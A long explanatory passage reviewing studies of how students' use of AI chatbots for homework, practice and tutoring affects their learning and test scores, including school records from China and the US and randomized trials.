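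Students in the county studied about 42 to 44 hours a week, 35 of them in class. Those who handed homework to AI saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5 to 6 percent of their study time, yet they lost 20 percent of their marks. Strömberg and colleagues give three possible reasons why the loss was so much larger than the share of study time saved. Students who outsource their weekend homework probably also outsource smaller tasks, which the platform didn't record. Homework is also a form of practice testing, which is unusually good for learning. And students who haven't done the homework may get less out of the next lesson.

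Students also lose more than the hours they save, because someone who copies answers for 45 minutes may learn almost nothing in that time. The main homework assignments took 7 to 9 hours a week, or 17 to 20 percent of all study time. If outsourced homework taught students nothing, and marks were proportional to hours of useful study, students who outsourced all of it would lose up to a fifth of their marks. Marks don't work this way, but the calculation makes a 20 percent loss less puzzling. It would still be a surprising average for all users, because only half of them were outsourcing fully after five months.

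Students normally take each entrance exam once, so the researchers had no earlier score on the same exam to compare with. As the "before" score, they used the monthly exam from just before the student started using AI, although it is a different kind of test. They also compared users with non-users who had similar earlier scores and backgrounds, and found losses of about 5 percent. As a check, they looked at the 2022 Zhongkao, which the grade 12 students had taken before using AI, and found that future users and non-users had scored almost exactly the same. Subjects also ranked similarly by size of loss in the entrance and monthly exams. Experts from outside the county's schools write the entrance exams, and two people mark each answer without knowing whose it is, which partly answers Henkel's worry about quality.

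Even a loss this large was not obvious to everyone. Because most students started using AI late, the researchers estimate that it lowered the county's average mark by only 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9 percent by June 2025. Each teacher usually sees a student's marks in one subject, and in a single subject even non-users lose 20 percent within six months about 4 percent of the time. Students saw all their marks, but the marks fell gradually, and students may not have connected the fall with their homework, which was going well.

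### American maths records

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, May 2026) uses records from ALEKS, an online maths program that more than four million students use each year. The study compared maths problems instead of students, without a survey of who used AI.

Some ALEKS problems are word problems, such as one about mixing two solutions. A student can paste the text into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Others ask students to read a graph and plot something on the screen with the program's tools, so there is no text to paste. Better software, or some other ordinary cause, should have made students faster at both kinds, whereas chatbot use should have made them faster mainly at word problems, and only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This is difference-in-differences again, comparing word problems with graph problems instead of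 AI users with non-users.

The researchers analysed 3.2 million records from mid-2015 to autumn 2025. After ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8 percent per quarter relative to graph problems, or about 27 percent over eleven quarters. The drop was 31 percent for high school students and 9 percent for middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. Time spent on graph problems was stable.

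Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would have continued without AI, the true declines are larger, at about 36 and 37 percent.

#### With and without a supervisor

Records of homework practice can't show whether students who saved time were learning less or just getting help. The researchers therefore turned to an ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course new students should take. Students take it either under supervision on campus or on their own. In about 7.7 million unsupervised answers, the time spent on word problems fell by 12 percent relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. In about 4.5 million supervised answers, it didn't change. Students had evidently not become better at word problems, since the time fell only when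 they were unsupervised.

The researchers measured what students knew using one randomly chosen question from each 30-question test that students retake after practising in the program. The program adapts the other questions to the student, which would have distorted the comparison. Relative to graph problems, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent under supervision but rose by 85 percent without it.

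The *odds* are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25 percent fall in the odds isn't a 25 percent fall in marks. If 60 percent of students used to get a word problem right, the odds were 1.5 (60 divided by 40). A 25 percent fall would lower the odds to 1.125, which means about 53 percent would get it right. An 85 percent rise would mean about 74 percent did. So a college that relied on unsupervised tests could think its new students were getting much better at word problems when they were getting worse.

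#### How far to trust the ALEKS results

The fall in supervised scores is much less certain than the fall in time. It is based on only 6,698 answers, and a plausible range for the drop in odds is 2 to 44 percent. The researchers also don't have practice records and supervised tests for the same students, so they can't tell whether the ones who rushed through word problems later did worse on them.

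The rise in unsupervised scores is strong evidence that students use AI in tests, but weaker evidence that AI is why they know less. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make supervised scores fall while unsupervised scores rose, but the two changes could have different causes. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will get more word problems right whatever they know. Supervised scores could have fallen partly because something else made word problems harder, such as weaker reading among students who missed school in the pandemic. The placement data on correct answers begin only in mid-2020, so they can't show much about earlier scores.

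Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth was an intern there. The company might prefer to blame outside chatbots when students who use its program do poorly, though it gains little from showing that students get around the program so easily.

The study does not rely on what students say about themselves, which can be unreliable. Rismanchian and other colleagues had earlier examined the work of 70 undergraduates, and more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Rismanchian had used ChatGPT to polish the English in his own papers. He told Barshay, in *From the Field*, that after several months, "I realized that I cannot write anymore". He stopped using it for writing but still uses it for coding.

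### Where the two studies agree and differ

In both countries, students did their homework faster after AI arrived, got better marks when they could use it and did worse when they couldn't. The two studies have different weaknesses. The Chinese study relies on students' memories of when they started using AI, and the American study has no data on which students used it. An error that accounts for one result probably wouldn't account for the other, so together they make a stronger case than either does alone.

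The Chinese researchers measured losses in all subjects among students who used AI, while the American researchers measured a change in one kind of maths problem among all students, whether or not they used AI. The 20 percent fall in marks and the 25 percent fall in odds are similar only by coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other.

The studies' results on age seem to conflict. In the Chinese county, younger students lost more than older ones, but in the American ALEKS data the youngest showed no sign of AI use. The American figures partly reflect how many students at each age have a chatbot and work alone with it, which grade 5 pupils seldom do, whereas the Chinese figures compare only students who had already started using AI. Supervision could explain both patterns, since Chinese high schools supervised older students more closely, while American students have more freedom as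 they get older.

The Chinese loss after five months of use shrank between 2023 and 2025, while the American gap in time spent kept widening. Both trends could occur if each user were losing less while the number of users grew, but the ALEKS records aren't enough to separate the two effects. The American comparison will also become harder to repeat, because AI agents that can see a screen and control a browser are starting to make graph problems as easy to hand over as word problems.

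## Randomized trials that take the AI away before the test

The school records leave some doubt about cause, and randomized trials can remove most of it. Since 2023, researchers have run many trials in which some people practise with a chatbot and everyone then takes the same test without one. The AI users learned less than the others in some trials and more in others, and in several there was no detectable difference.

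People can learn less than a comparison group without losing a skill. Trattner (2026) makes this point in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* about people who practise checking facts with AI, but it also applies to maths. If one student goes from 30 marks to 60 by practising from a textbook and another goes from 30 to 50 with a chatbot, the second did worse but still improved by 20 marks.

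### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. The school assigns students to classes at random, and the researchers chose which classes would practise with a plain chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints, or only books and notes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so students could raise their grades by copying during practice, as they can with homework.

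Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The plain one had instructions to tutor students but also to do as they asked, so it usually gave the solution to anyone who wanted it. The second had the teachers' solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions never to reveal the full solution. One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, this second chatbot had to start by asking what he knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If he said the slope was 2, it had to warn him that he hadn't yet solved the equation for *y*.

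The researchers' estimates come to these average marks out of 100:

| Students practised with | Practice problems, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

Students using the plain chatbot gained 48 percent in practice, much less than the 127 percent gain among those whose chatbot gave hints. Their 17 percent loss on the exam was only about 5 marks, or 0.19 SD, because the exam was hard and everybody's scores were low.

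Students with hints scored 33 marks lower on the exam than in practice, while students with the plain chatbot scored only 15 marks lower. Yet the plain chatbot was the one that reduced learning. The drop shows how much the help had raised practice marks. To tell whether students learned less, we have to compare their exam marks with those of students who never had the help.

#### Copied answers or wrong answers

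The plain chatbot could have harmed students by misleading them, because GPT-4 often got the practice problems wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 problems ten times, it was right 51 percent of the time, made reasoning errors 42 percent, and made arithmetic errors 8 percent.

But the chatbot's wrong answers don't seem to explain the exam results. Students with the plain chatbot did worse on practice problems that GPT-4 tended to reason about wrongly, but they lost no more marks than usual on the matching exam problems. GPT-4's arithmetic slips hurt their practice marks about as much as its bad reasoning did, although high school students should be able to catch a slip if they read the working. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying. The chat records support this, since students with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer.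 Students with hints sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried the problem themselves and asked about the part they were stuck on.

The chatbot that gave hints also had the correct solutions, so the trial can't separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy. Today's chatbots would get nearly all these problems right, so students who copied from one would get better practice marks than the Turkish students. Whether they would learn any more probably depends on whether they read the solutions, as the students in the worked-example experiments did.

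Distraction by laptops is also an unlikely explanation. The students with hints had laptops and scored as well as the students with books, who had none.

It is less clear which students lost most. In *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review of the evidence for Microsoft, Walker and Vorvoreanu report that the harm was greatest for the weakest students. But in their 2024 working paper, Bastani and colleagues had found little or no evidence that the effects differed between kinds of student. In the Chinese county, the students with the best marks lost most.

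The hints prevented the loss, but students who had them did no better on the exam than students with books, even though they got more than twice as many marks in practice. Perhaps the chatbot supplied the step that students had to find for themselves in the exam. That would fit the older experiments on guided movement, in which guidance improved people's performance during practice but not later.

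### Equal time on an unfamiliar topic

The clearest gain comes from a trial that Contractor and Reyes ran at Middlebury College in spring 2025 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They randomly assigned each of the 211 undergraduates a topic that few of them knew much about: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use ChatGPT and the web, and half could use only the web. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions unaided. A week later they came back and, unexpectedly, had to take a ten-question test and write another essay on the same topic, both without help.

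Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the second would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. The lead shrank more steeply in points, from 7.2 to 3.9, because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out. These figures include the roughly 30 percent of students with access to ChatGPT who didn't use it. For those who did, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of about 0.4 SD on the first test and 0.3 SD on the second, a week later.

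Graders who didn't know who had used AI, and a language model, also rated the AI group's first essays higher, by 0.34 SD on average. The chatbot's own writing accounted for some of that gap, because a detector classed 22 percentage points more of the AI group's text as machine-written. The second essays contained almost no AI text, and the AI group's were still 0.24 SD better, though chance could explain that gap about as easily as the gap in test scores.

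Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but the AI group spent a smaller share of that time writing (by 5 percentage points) and a larger share reading and searching (by 4). This probably helped them on tests of facts and concepts. One essay can't show whether someone who always writes this way will become a worse writer.

#### Cheating on the first test

Students who had just been using AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. About 11 percent of them later admitted using something they shouldn't have, compared with 1 percent of the other group. Proctors caught about 8 percent of the AI group and 3 percent of the other group. When Contractor and Reyes left out the students whom proctors had caught, the AI group's lead on the first test shrank from 0.28 SD to 0.24 SD. When they left out the students who admitted breaking the rules, the lead was 0.15 SD.

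As much as half of the immediate gain could be due to cheating. The evidence for a gain a week later is statistically weaker, but it doesn't have this problem, because nobody reported cheating on the second test and the proctors saw none.

#### How the students used ChatGPT

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61 percent had it work with them, mostly by explaining things, 9 percent had it do the work for them, and 27 percent did both.

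| Compared with students who had no AI | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later | First test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI explained | 0.09 SD higher | 0.23 higher | 0.34 higher | 0.24 higher |
| AI did the work | 1.50 SD higher | 0.14 lower | 0.29 higher | 0.24 lower |
| Both | 0.89 SD higher | 0.25 higher | 0.58 higher | 0.28 higher |

The middle row is what a worried teacher would expect. Students who handed the essay over to ChatGPT got by far the best marks for it but showed no benefit a week later. But that row describes only seven students. Five of them were men, compared with about a quarter of the students who asked for explanations, so the groups probably differed in other ways too. Students who asked for explanations and also let ChatGPT write part of the essay did at least as well on both tests as those who only asked for explanations, which doesn't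 fit a simple story about outsourcing.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, found a much larger loss than the Turkish trial did. Its 52 participants completed two short programming tasks in Python using Trio, a fairly new library (a package of ready-made code) for running several processes at once. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other code ran. Half the participants had an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

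The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz and the others about 66 percent. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 percent, or two letter grades. The 17 percent loss in Turkey was smaller, at 5 marks in 100 (0.19 SD) compared with about 17 here (0.74 SD). The AI group was not significantly faster.

A blog post, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the conclusion doesn't hold. The participants worked against the clock on a job-interview website that didn't seem to have the code completion programmers normally rely on. In pilot runs, people without AI kept running out of time because they struggled with punctuation and formatting, until the researchers added a short guide. So the trial may have compared good tools with bad ones more than AI with no AI. The critic also objects that the researchers recruited people through a crowd-working platform and tested them immediately,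 whereas a teacher would normally check again later.

The complaint about tools seems fair for speed but weaker for the quiz, because stress and poor tools should have lowered the scores of the group without AI, and that group scored higher. Struggling with the code may still have taught them things about Trio that they would have missed with ordinary tools, in which case the trial overstates how much learning is lost by using AI. The trial is also limited by its small sample of 52 people and its lack of a later test.

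The researchers used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into six patterns. Four people handed everything to the AI and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Four started with questions but then handed the work over (35 percent), and four had the AI fix one error after another (24 percent). The other twelve asked only about concepts (65 percent), asked for code with explanations (68 percent), or had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it (86 percent, though only two people did this). Together, these twelve averaged about 69 percent, slightly above the people who had no AI, while the first twelve averaged about 33 percent.

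The split is striking, but people chose how to work, and those who already knew more may have asked better questions. Time spent doesn't explain the split, because the people who had the AI fix their errors were the slowest and scored lowest. Both they and the people who asked only about concepts ran into many errors, but the people who asked about concepts solved theirs on their own.

### Giving up sooner

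A low score right after someone loses a chatbot could have another cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments in maths and reading. According to Rismanchian and colleagues' summary, people did better while they had AI, but then persisted less and did worse on tasks without it. Contractor and Reyes report that participants who had asked the AI for hints scored 0.29 SD higher on the unaided problems than those who had asked for answers. This comparison, too, is between people who chose how to use the AI.

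Someone who has been getting answers on request may be less willing to struggle with the next problem alone, even if she learned as much as anybody else. This could explain part of the losses among the Turkish students and the programmers, who took their tests right after using AI. If so, those trials overstate how much learning was lost. A teacher would still have reason to worry if a student who used AI on Monday gave up sooner on Tuesday's homework. Trattner points out that Liu's results don't establish a lasting loss of skill, because participants did the unaided tasks immediately after using AI.

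### Recall after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates learning about artificial intelligence to study either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test after 45 days. According to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10, 16 percent lower than the other group's 6.85. A temporary reluctance to work alone could hardly explain a difference six weeks later.

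This trial's main strength is the delay before the test. The test was also a surprise, so nobody had a reason to revise and close the gap. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, adds that AI tools can speed up initial learning. If the ChatGPT group finished sooner, some of its lower score may come from spending less time on the material. The result would then be quite a good measure of ChatGPT's effect on assignments that students can stop working on when they like, but a poor measure of its effect on an hour of study.

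### Comparisons with other ways of studying

Kreijkes and colleagues (2026), a team with links to Microsoft, compared AI with note-taking in secondary schools. Students read passages and later answered questions about them. Contractor and Reyes report that students who had to take notes as well as use the AI did 0.13 to 0.14 SD better than those who used the AI alone.

The effect is small, and it shows only that taking notes adds something to using AI, not that reading with AI is worse than reading with neither AI nor notes. Taking notes is a demanding way to read because students have to select and rephrase, and many students who read without AI don't do it. Trattner points out that the same tool can look helpful when compared with no practice and harmful when compared with active practice. Anyone reporting either result needs to say what the comparison students were doing.

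*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial outside schools, in which 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with less education and by 0.83 SD among people with more. The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root of the problem and recall details of the case. The people who had used AI did no worse, and those with less education did 0.17 SD better.

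These questions were about the case participants had just worked on, so they tested whether people understood what they had handed in, not whether they could solve a new case. Cruces and colleagues say they weren't measuring skill in general. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the task however much effort they put in, but they did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had put in much effort themselves.

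### Trials that found no difference

At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas taught the same antitrust course to two classes in a row. According to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, 29 students could use tools such as ChatGPT, with guidance, but had to disclose it, while 28 could not use them and got other support. Both classes took paper exams without notes or technology. The study found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades, but the AI class reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation. Rojas thinks AI helped them learn "more efficiently and confidently".

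Rojas's study wasn't a randomized trial. He gave AI to the afternoon class, which usually does slightly worse, so that any advantage would be more convincing. With classes this small, he could easily have missed a loss as large as the one in Turkey or a gain as large as the one at Middlebury.

Larger trials have also found no difference. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which Franco and colleagues (2026) gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a short lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice questions. On the exam, students who had practised with ChatGPT did about as well as students who could only browse the web (0.04 SD better), although they had attempted fewer practice questions. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students in Munich a 90-minute Java exercise. ChatGPT helped with the exercise, but on a supervised test afterwards, students who had used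 it had learned as much as those who hadn't, to within 0.01 SD.

In an older trial, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Those with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, did far better during training (by 1.67 SD), but only about as well as the others on a test right afterwards. A week later they may have been 0.41 SD better at modifying code, but the sample was too small to be sure.

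### Brain recordings of essay writers

An experiment often cited alongside these trials recorded brain activity. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people wear a 32-electrode headset while writing essays on topics from the SAT, an American college entrance test. One group could use only ChatGPT, one could search the web without AI, and one had no outside help. According to *Your brain and ChatGPT*, a news article about the study, the researchers claim that the AI assistant reduces effort at the time but builds up a "cognitive debt", a lack of critical engagement that affects memory and creativity. The Microsoft review lists the study among those that found AI harmful.

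Each group had 18 people, which even a fairly sympathetic investment newsletter, *Your brain on ChatGPT*, calls a significant weakness. The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that brain activity during a task doesn't measure learning. Someone who has ChatGPT write most of an essay is doing less, so her brain will probably be less active, but that doesn't show she has become worse at writing. Less activity isn't always a bad sign either, because people often need less effort for things they have practised. To show that ChatGPT had damaged anyone's writing or thinking, researchers would have to test many more people later, without it, on new work. The recordings can't establish such a loss, though they may help to explain one that other trials have measured.

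### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Chatbot | Delay before the unaided test | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high school students | GPT-4, plain | None | 0.19 SD lower |
| | | GPT-4, giving hints | None | About equal |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | GPT-4o | None | 0.28 SD higher |
| | | | One week | 0.21 SD higher |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | AI chat assistant | None | 0.74 SD lower |
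| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates | ChatGPT | 45 days | 1.1 marks out of 10 lower |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | GPT-4.1 | None | No worse |

Giving students equal time doesn't guarantee that AI will help them learn. At Middlebury, everybody worked for about as long, and the AI group gained. But the Turkish students also practised for a fixed period, and the programmers with AI took about as long as those without, and in both studies the AI users did worse. Equal time does prevent one kind of harm, which is that AI can let students stop early, as many did in the Chinese county. Contractor and Reyes accept that their laboratory offered students little else to do, and they don't claim that AI will raise learning overall.

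The results fit better with whether students got answers or explanations. The plain chatbot in Turkey gave answers and the students learned less, while most of the ChatGPT users at Middlebury asked for explanations and learned more. Much of this evidence compares people who chose how to use AI, so the pattern could reflect how keen the students were. The best evidence comes from trials that also randomly assigned how students used AI. In Turkey, students given hints did 0.18 SD better on the exam than students with the plain chatbot. Contractor and Reyes also cite Hou and colleagues (2026), who had 95 undergraduates review construction engineering. An AI assistant alone made almost no difference compared with lecture slides (0.09 SD), but students who also had a structured set of prompts to follow did 0.86 SD better than those with slides.

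Advice and tutoring chatbots don't always help students learn more. In the Nottingham trial, students who got written advice on using ChatGPT to learn pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't improve. In Munich, a chatbot designed to tutor students taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT. A chatbot that teaches better than one that gives answers may still teach no better than a book, as happened with the Turkish students who got hints.

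It also seems to matter whether the test covers the work the AI did. The Turkish exam had students solve the same kinds of problem that the chatbot had just solved for them. At Middlebury, the chatbot could do the writing, but the multiple-choice tests covered facts that students still had to read about. The result might have been different if Contractor and Reyes had tested how well students could plan an essay on a new topic.

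The results don't divide neatly by how long after AI use the test was given. Losses appeared immediately in Turkey and after 45 days in Barcaui's trial, while the gain at Middlebury was still there after a week, though perhaps smaller. Most of these people used AI for only one session, and a longer delay before the test can't make up for that. The Turkish students had four sessions, and in the Chinese county the loss kept growing for about six months.

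## Help that teaches and help that replaces the work

In the trials, students who asked a chatbot for explanations mostly did better later than students who asked it for answers, but many asked for both. *Tutoring use*, unlike homework outsourcing, means getting explanations, hints or feedback from a tool while still doing the work. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who review studies of AI in education for Stanford University, make nearly the same distinction between AI for "learning support" and AI for "producing work".

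What counts as "the work" depends on why the teacher set the assignment. A student who has a chatbot translate a French article for a geography project skips the French but can still do the geography. If her French teacher set the article as a translation exercise, she has skipped the whole assignment. In doubtful cases, we can ask which steps the teacher wanted the student to practise and whether she did them.

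### Cases near the line

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a first draft of an essay on the causes of the First World War, then rewrites it. She practises editing and probably learns some history, since it is hard to rewrite a paragraph well without understanding it. But she doesn't have to choose the argument or decide what to leave out, and practising those skills is a large part of why history teachers set essays.

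Some students in the Middlebury trial used ChatGPT both to explain the topic and to write. A detector classed 57 percent of their text as machine-written, yet they did at least as well on the tests of facts as students who had only asked for explanations. A teacher who judged their learning by how much of the essay they wrote themselves would have underestimated how many facts they learned, though perhaps not how much they learned about writing.

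A student who tries an equation, gets stuck and asks for the full solution is also a borderline case. If she studies the solution and then solves the next equation alone, she is using it as a worked example, which can be the best help for a novice. Full answers can even work better than hints. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 199 American college students, who did better on a later test when a chatbot immediately gave them the right answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. The students who got hints did worse even though they felt more independent and reported more mental effort.

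An online maths program used by middle school students in Tennessee showed them a step-by-step example after a wrong answer, but Barshay explains that a student can easily skim it without finding out what went wrong. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy with more than 6,000 of these students by adding an AI tutor, Numi, that walked them through the mistake. According to Walker and colleagues, the tutor clearly improved students' scores on the material they had practised only when the program also made them get three questions right in a row before moving on. The researchers found no clear improvement overall on a later test.

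The older experiments on guessing support a popular rule for AI in schools, that students must try a task before using AI. But Walker and colleagues also report a study of American college students in which those who had to try first learned no more than the others. Students can satisfy the rule by typing anything, so its effect may depend on how hard they try.

The third doubtful case is having an essay corrected. If the chatbot returns a clean copy and the student hands it in, the chatbot has done the proofreading. If it tells her that her third paragraph contradicts her first, and she works out how to fix it, she has done the revising herself. That is tutoring use, but it may not teach her much. In a trial at an American university, teaching assistants who got suggestions from AI gave students nearly twice as much feedback. The students' revised work scored higher, but they did no better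 on a test afterwards. Feedback can improve an essay without teaching the student to notice the same problems in the next one.

People can disagree about whether ChatGPT taught a student or did the work for them, even when they have read the whole conversation. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant sort the Middlebury chat logs and a language model check the sorting. The assistant counted seven students who had ChatGPT do the work for them, and the model counted 18. The finding that such students lost their advantage within a week is based on the assistant's seven, so it may depend on who did the sorting.

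### A model of the two effects

Contractor and Reyes also built a mathematical model of a student who has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it. She divides her effort between research, which means reading and searching, and writing. Both teach her something. Leaving out the parts that deal with essay marks and the cost of effort, what she learns is:

knowledge = (*a* + *t*) × *R* + *b* × *W*

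*R* is her effort on research and *W* is her effort on writing. She learns *a* from each unit of research and *b* from each unit of writing. AI can add *t* to what she learns from each unit of research, because she can ask it to explain what she doesn't understand. Without AI, *t* is zero.

In the formula, *t* can only help, so the harm from AI comes through *R* and *W*, which she chooses. Without AI, she works both to learn the subject and to write a good essay. If a chatbot writes the essay, her own work no longer improves it, so only the first reason is left. In the model, she then puts less effort into both research and writing, and cuts writing by a larger proportion.

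Suppose she would spend three hours on each activity without AI and learn 10 points' worth of knowledge an hour. Suppose also that with AI explanations, she learns 15 points an hour from research.

| | Research | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 hours at 10 points | 3 hours at 10 points | 60 |
| AI explains, and she writes the essay | 4 hours at 15 points | 3 hours at 10 points | 90 |
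| AI explains and also writes the essay | 2 hours at 15 points | 1 hour at 10 points | 40 |

When she writes the essay herself, AI helps her learn more, partly because each hour of research teaches her more and she does more research. When she hands the essay over to AI, she learns a third less than she would without it, even though each hour of research still teaches her more. With only two hours of research and one of writing, each hour of research would have to teach her 25 points, two and a half times as much as without AI, for her to learn as much overall as she would without it.

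The model is about effort, and hours are only a stand-in for it. A student who sits at her desk for the full three hours but thinks half as hard has also cut her effort. This may be why equal practice time didn't protect the Turkish students who copied from the plain chatbot.

#### Who hands over the essay

In the model, a student lets the chatbot write her essay when its version is good enough compared with her own, and she is less likely to do so the more she values knowing the subject. A better chatbot may explain things more clearly, which raises *t*, but it also writes better essays, which tempts more students to stop writing their own.

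In Contractor and Reyes's model, raising the reward for a good essay makes students less likely to have a chatbot write it, as long as they could write a better one themselves. An undecided student would accept a slightly worse essay to save effort, so she has more reason to write it herself if essay marks matter more. Once the chatbot writes at least as well as she does, higher essay marks give her no reason to do the writing, though an unassisted exam still gives her a reason to learn the subject.

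Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, students who cared only about their grades still learned, because they had to read and write to earn them. Even if some of Thamus's pupils wanted only to seem wise, an essay assignment would have made them learn something.

The model clarifies the problem, but it isn't much evidence. Contractor and Reyes designed it to explain results they already had, and with other numbers it could explain the opposite results. They also assume that tutoring always makes research more productive, whereas the Turkish students who got hints learned no more than students with books. Experiments that randomly vary how students use the same tool provide better support. In a Chilean econometrics course, encouraging students to use a course chatbot before the midterm raised their use of it but not their marks. Before the final exam, some students got guidance on using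 it to learn, and Contractor and Reyes estimate the gain from this guidance at 0.22 standard deviations.

### Tutors that raised scores

Several teams have built or adapted chatbots to teach, and the best-known success is from Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students learn one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class. Half of the students, chosen at random, used the tutor first. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

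The classroom lessons were a strong comparison because students spent them working on problems together, the kind of class that beat a polished lecture in the earlier Harvard experiment, which Kestin and Miller had also worked on. But Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, attributes the result to features that ordinary chatbots lack. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions in advance. It gave help one step at a time and required students to try before they got an explanation. The researchers also wrote the tests, which covered exactly the material that the tutor had just taught.

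Supervision probably helped too. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, staff scheduled and watched the "at-home" sessions over Zoom, and even motivated Harvard students might not have used the tutor regularly on their own. Kestin, who was also trying the tutor as a homework assistant, told KQED that it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones. The trial is good evidence that a carefully prepared tutor can introduce a topic well, but it covered only two lessons, so it can't show how students would use such a tutor over a year of homework.

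In the other well-known success, teachers guided students' conversations with the AI. Contractor and Reyes list this World Bank trial by De Simone and colleagues (2025), in which Nigerian students in their first year of senior secondary school used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in after-school English sessions for six weeks. They scored 0.23 SD higher in English than students randomly assigned not to take part, and girls and students with higher initial marks gained most.

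The students left out of the programme got no extra lessons. Some of the gain must come from spending more time on English with a teacher, and the trial can't separate this from the effect of Copilot. It does show that a school with few resources can run a useful programme around a general chatbot. It is still unclear whether a teacher with a textbook could have done as well in the same hours, and the answer matters to a school deciding what to buy.

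#### Students who ignore the tutor

When schools use AI tutors over a longer period, many students hardly talk to them. Khanmigo, a chatbot from the education non-profit Khan Academy, asks guiding questions and withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in Tennessee middle schools, during daily sessions that students below grade level already attended. Students who used it made gains similar to those from practising on Khan Academy without AI.

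Nearly all the students (96 percent) used Khanmigo at some point, but half of them wrote to it on no more than about one practice day in three. The median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor would have been most useful. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A tutor that refuses to give answers can prevent copying, but students may stop messaging it.

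*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths website that 6,000 middle school students in Arizona could use in 2025–26. Its tutor can speak through a cartoon avatar of the student's own teacher, and teachers choose the problems. The half of students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The researchers don't claim that Goblins caused the gain, because students who practise regularly may be keener on maths to begin with.

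### A tutor that lowered grades

Jing Liu, who led the Goblins study, also led a trial at the University of Maryland that had nearly the opposite result. (A different Liu ran the experiments on giving up sooner.) The university had built a study assistant on GPT-4o and wanted to test it before giving it to all 40,000 students. The assistant answered questions using course materials the instructor had selected. For *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add it to their course websites in autumn 2025. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from science to the humanities.

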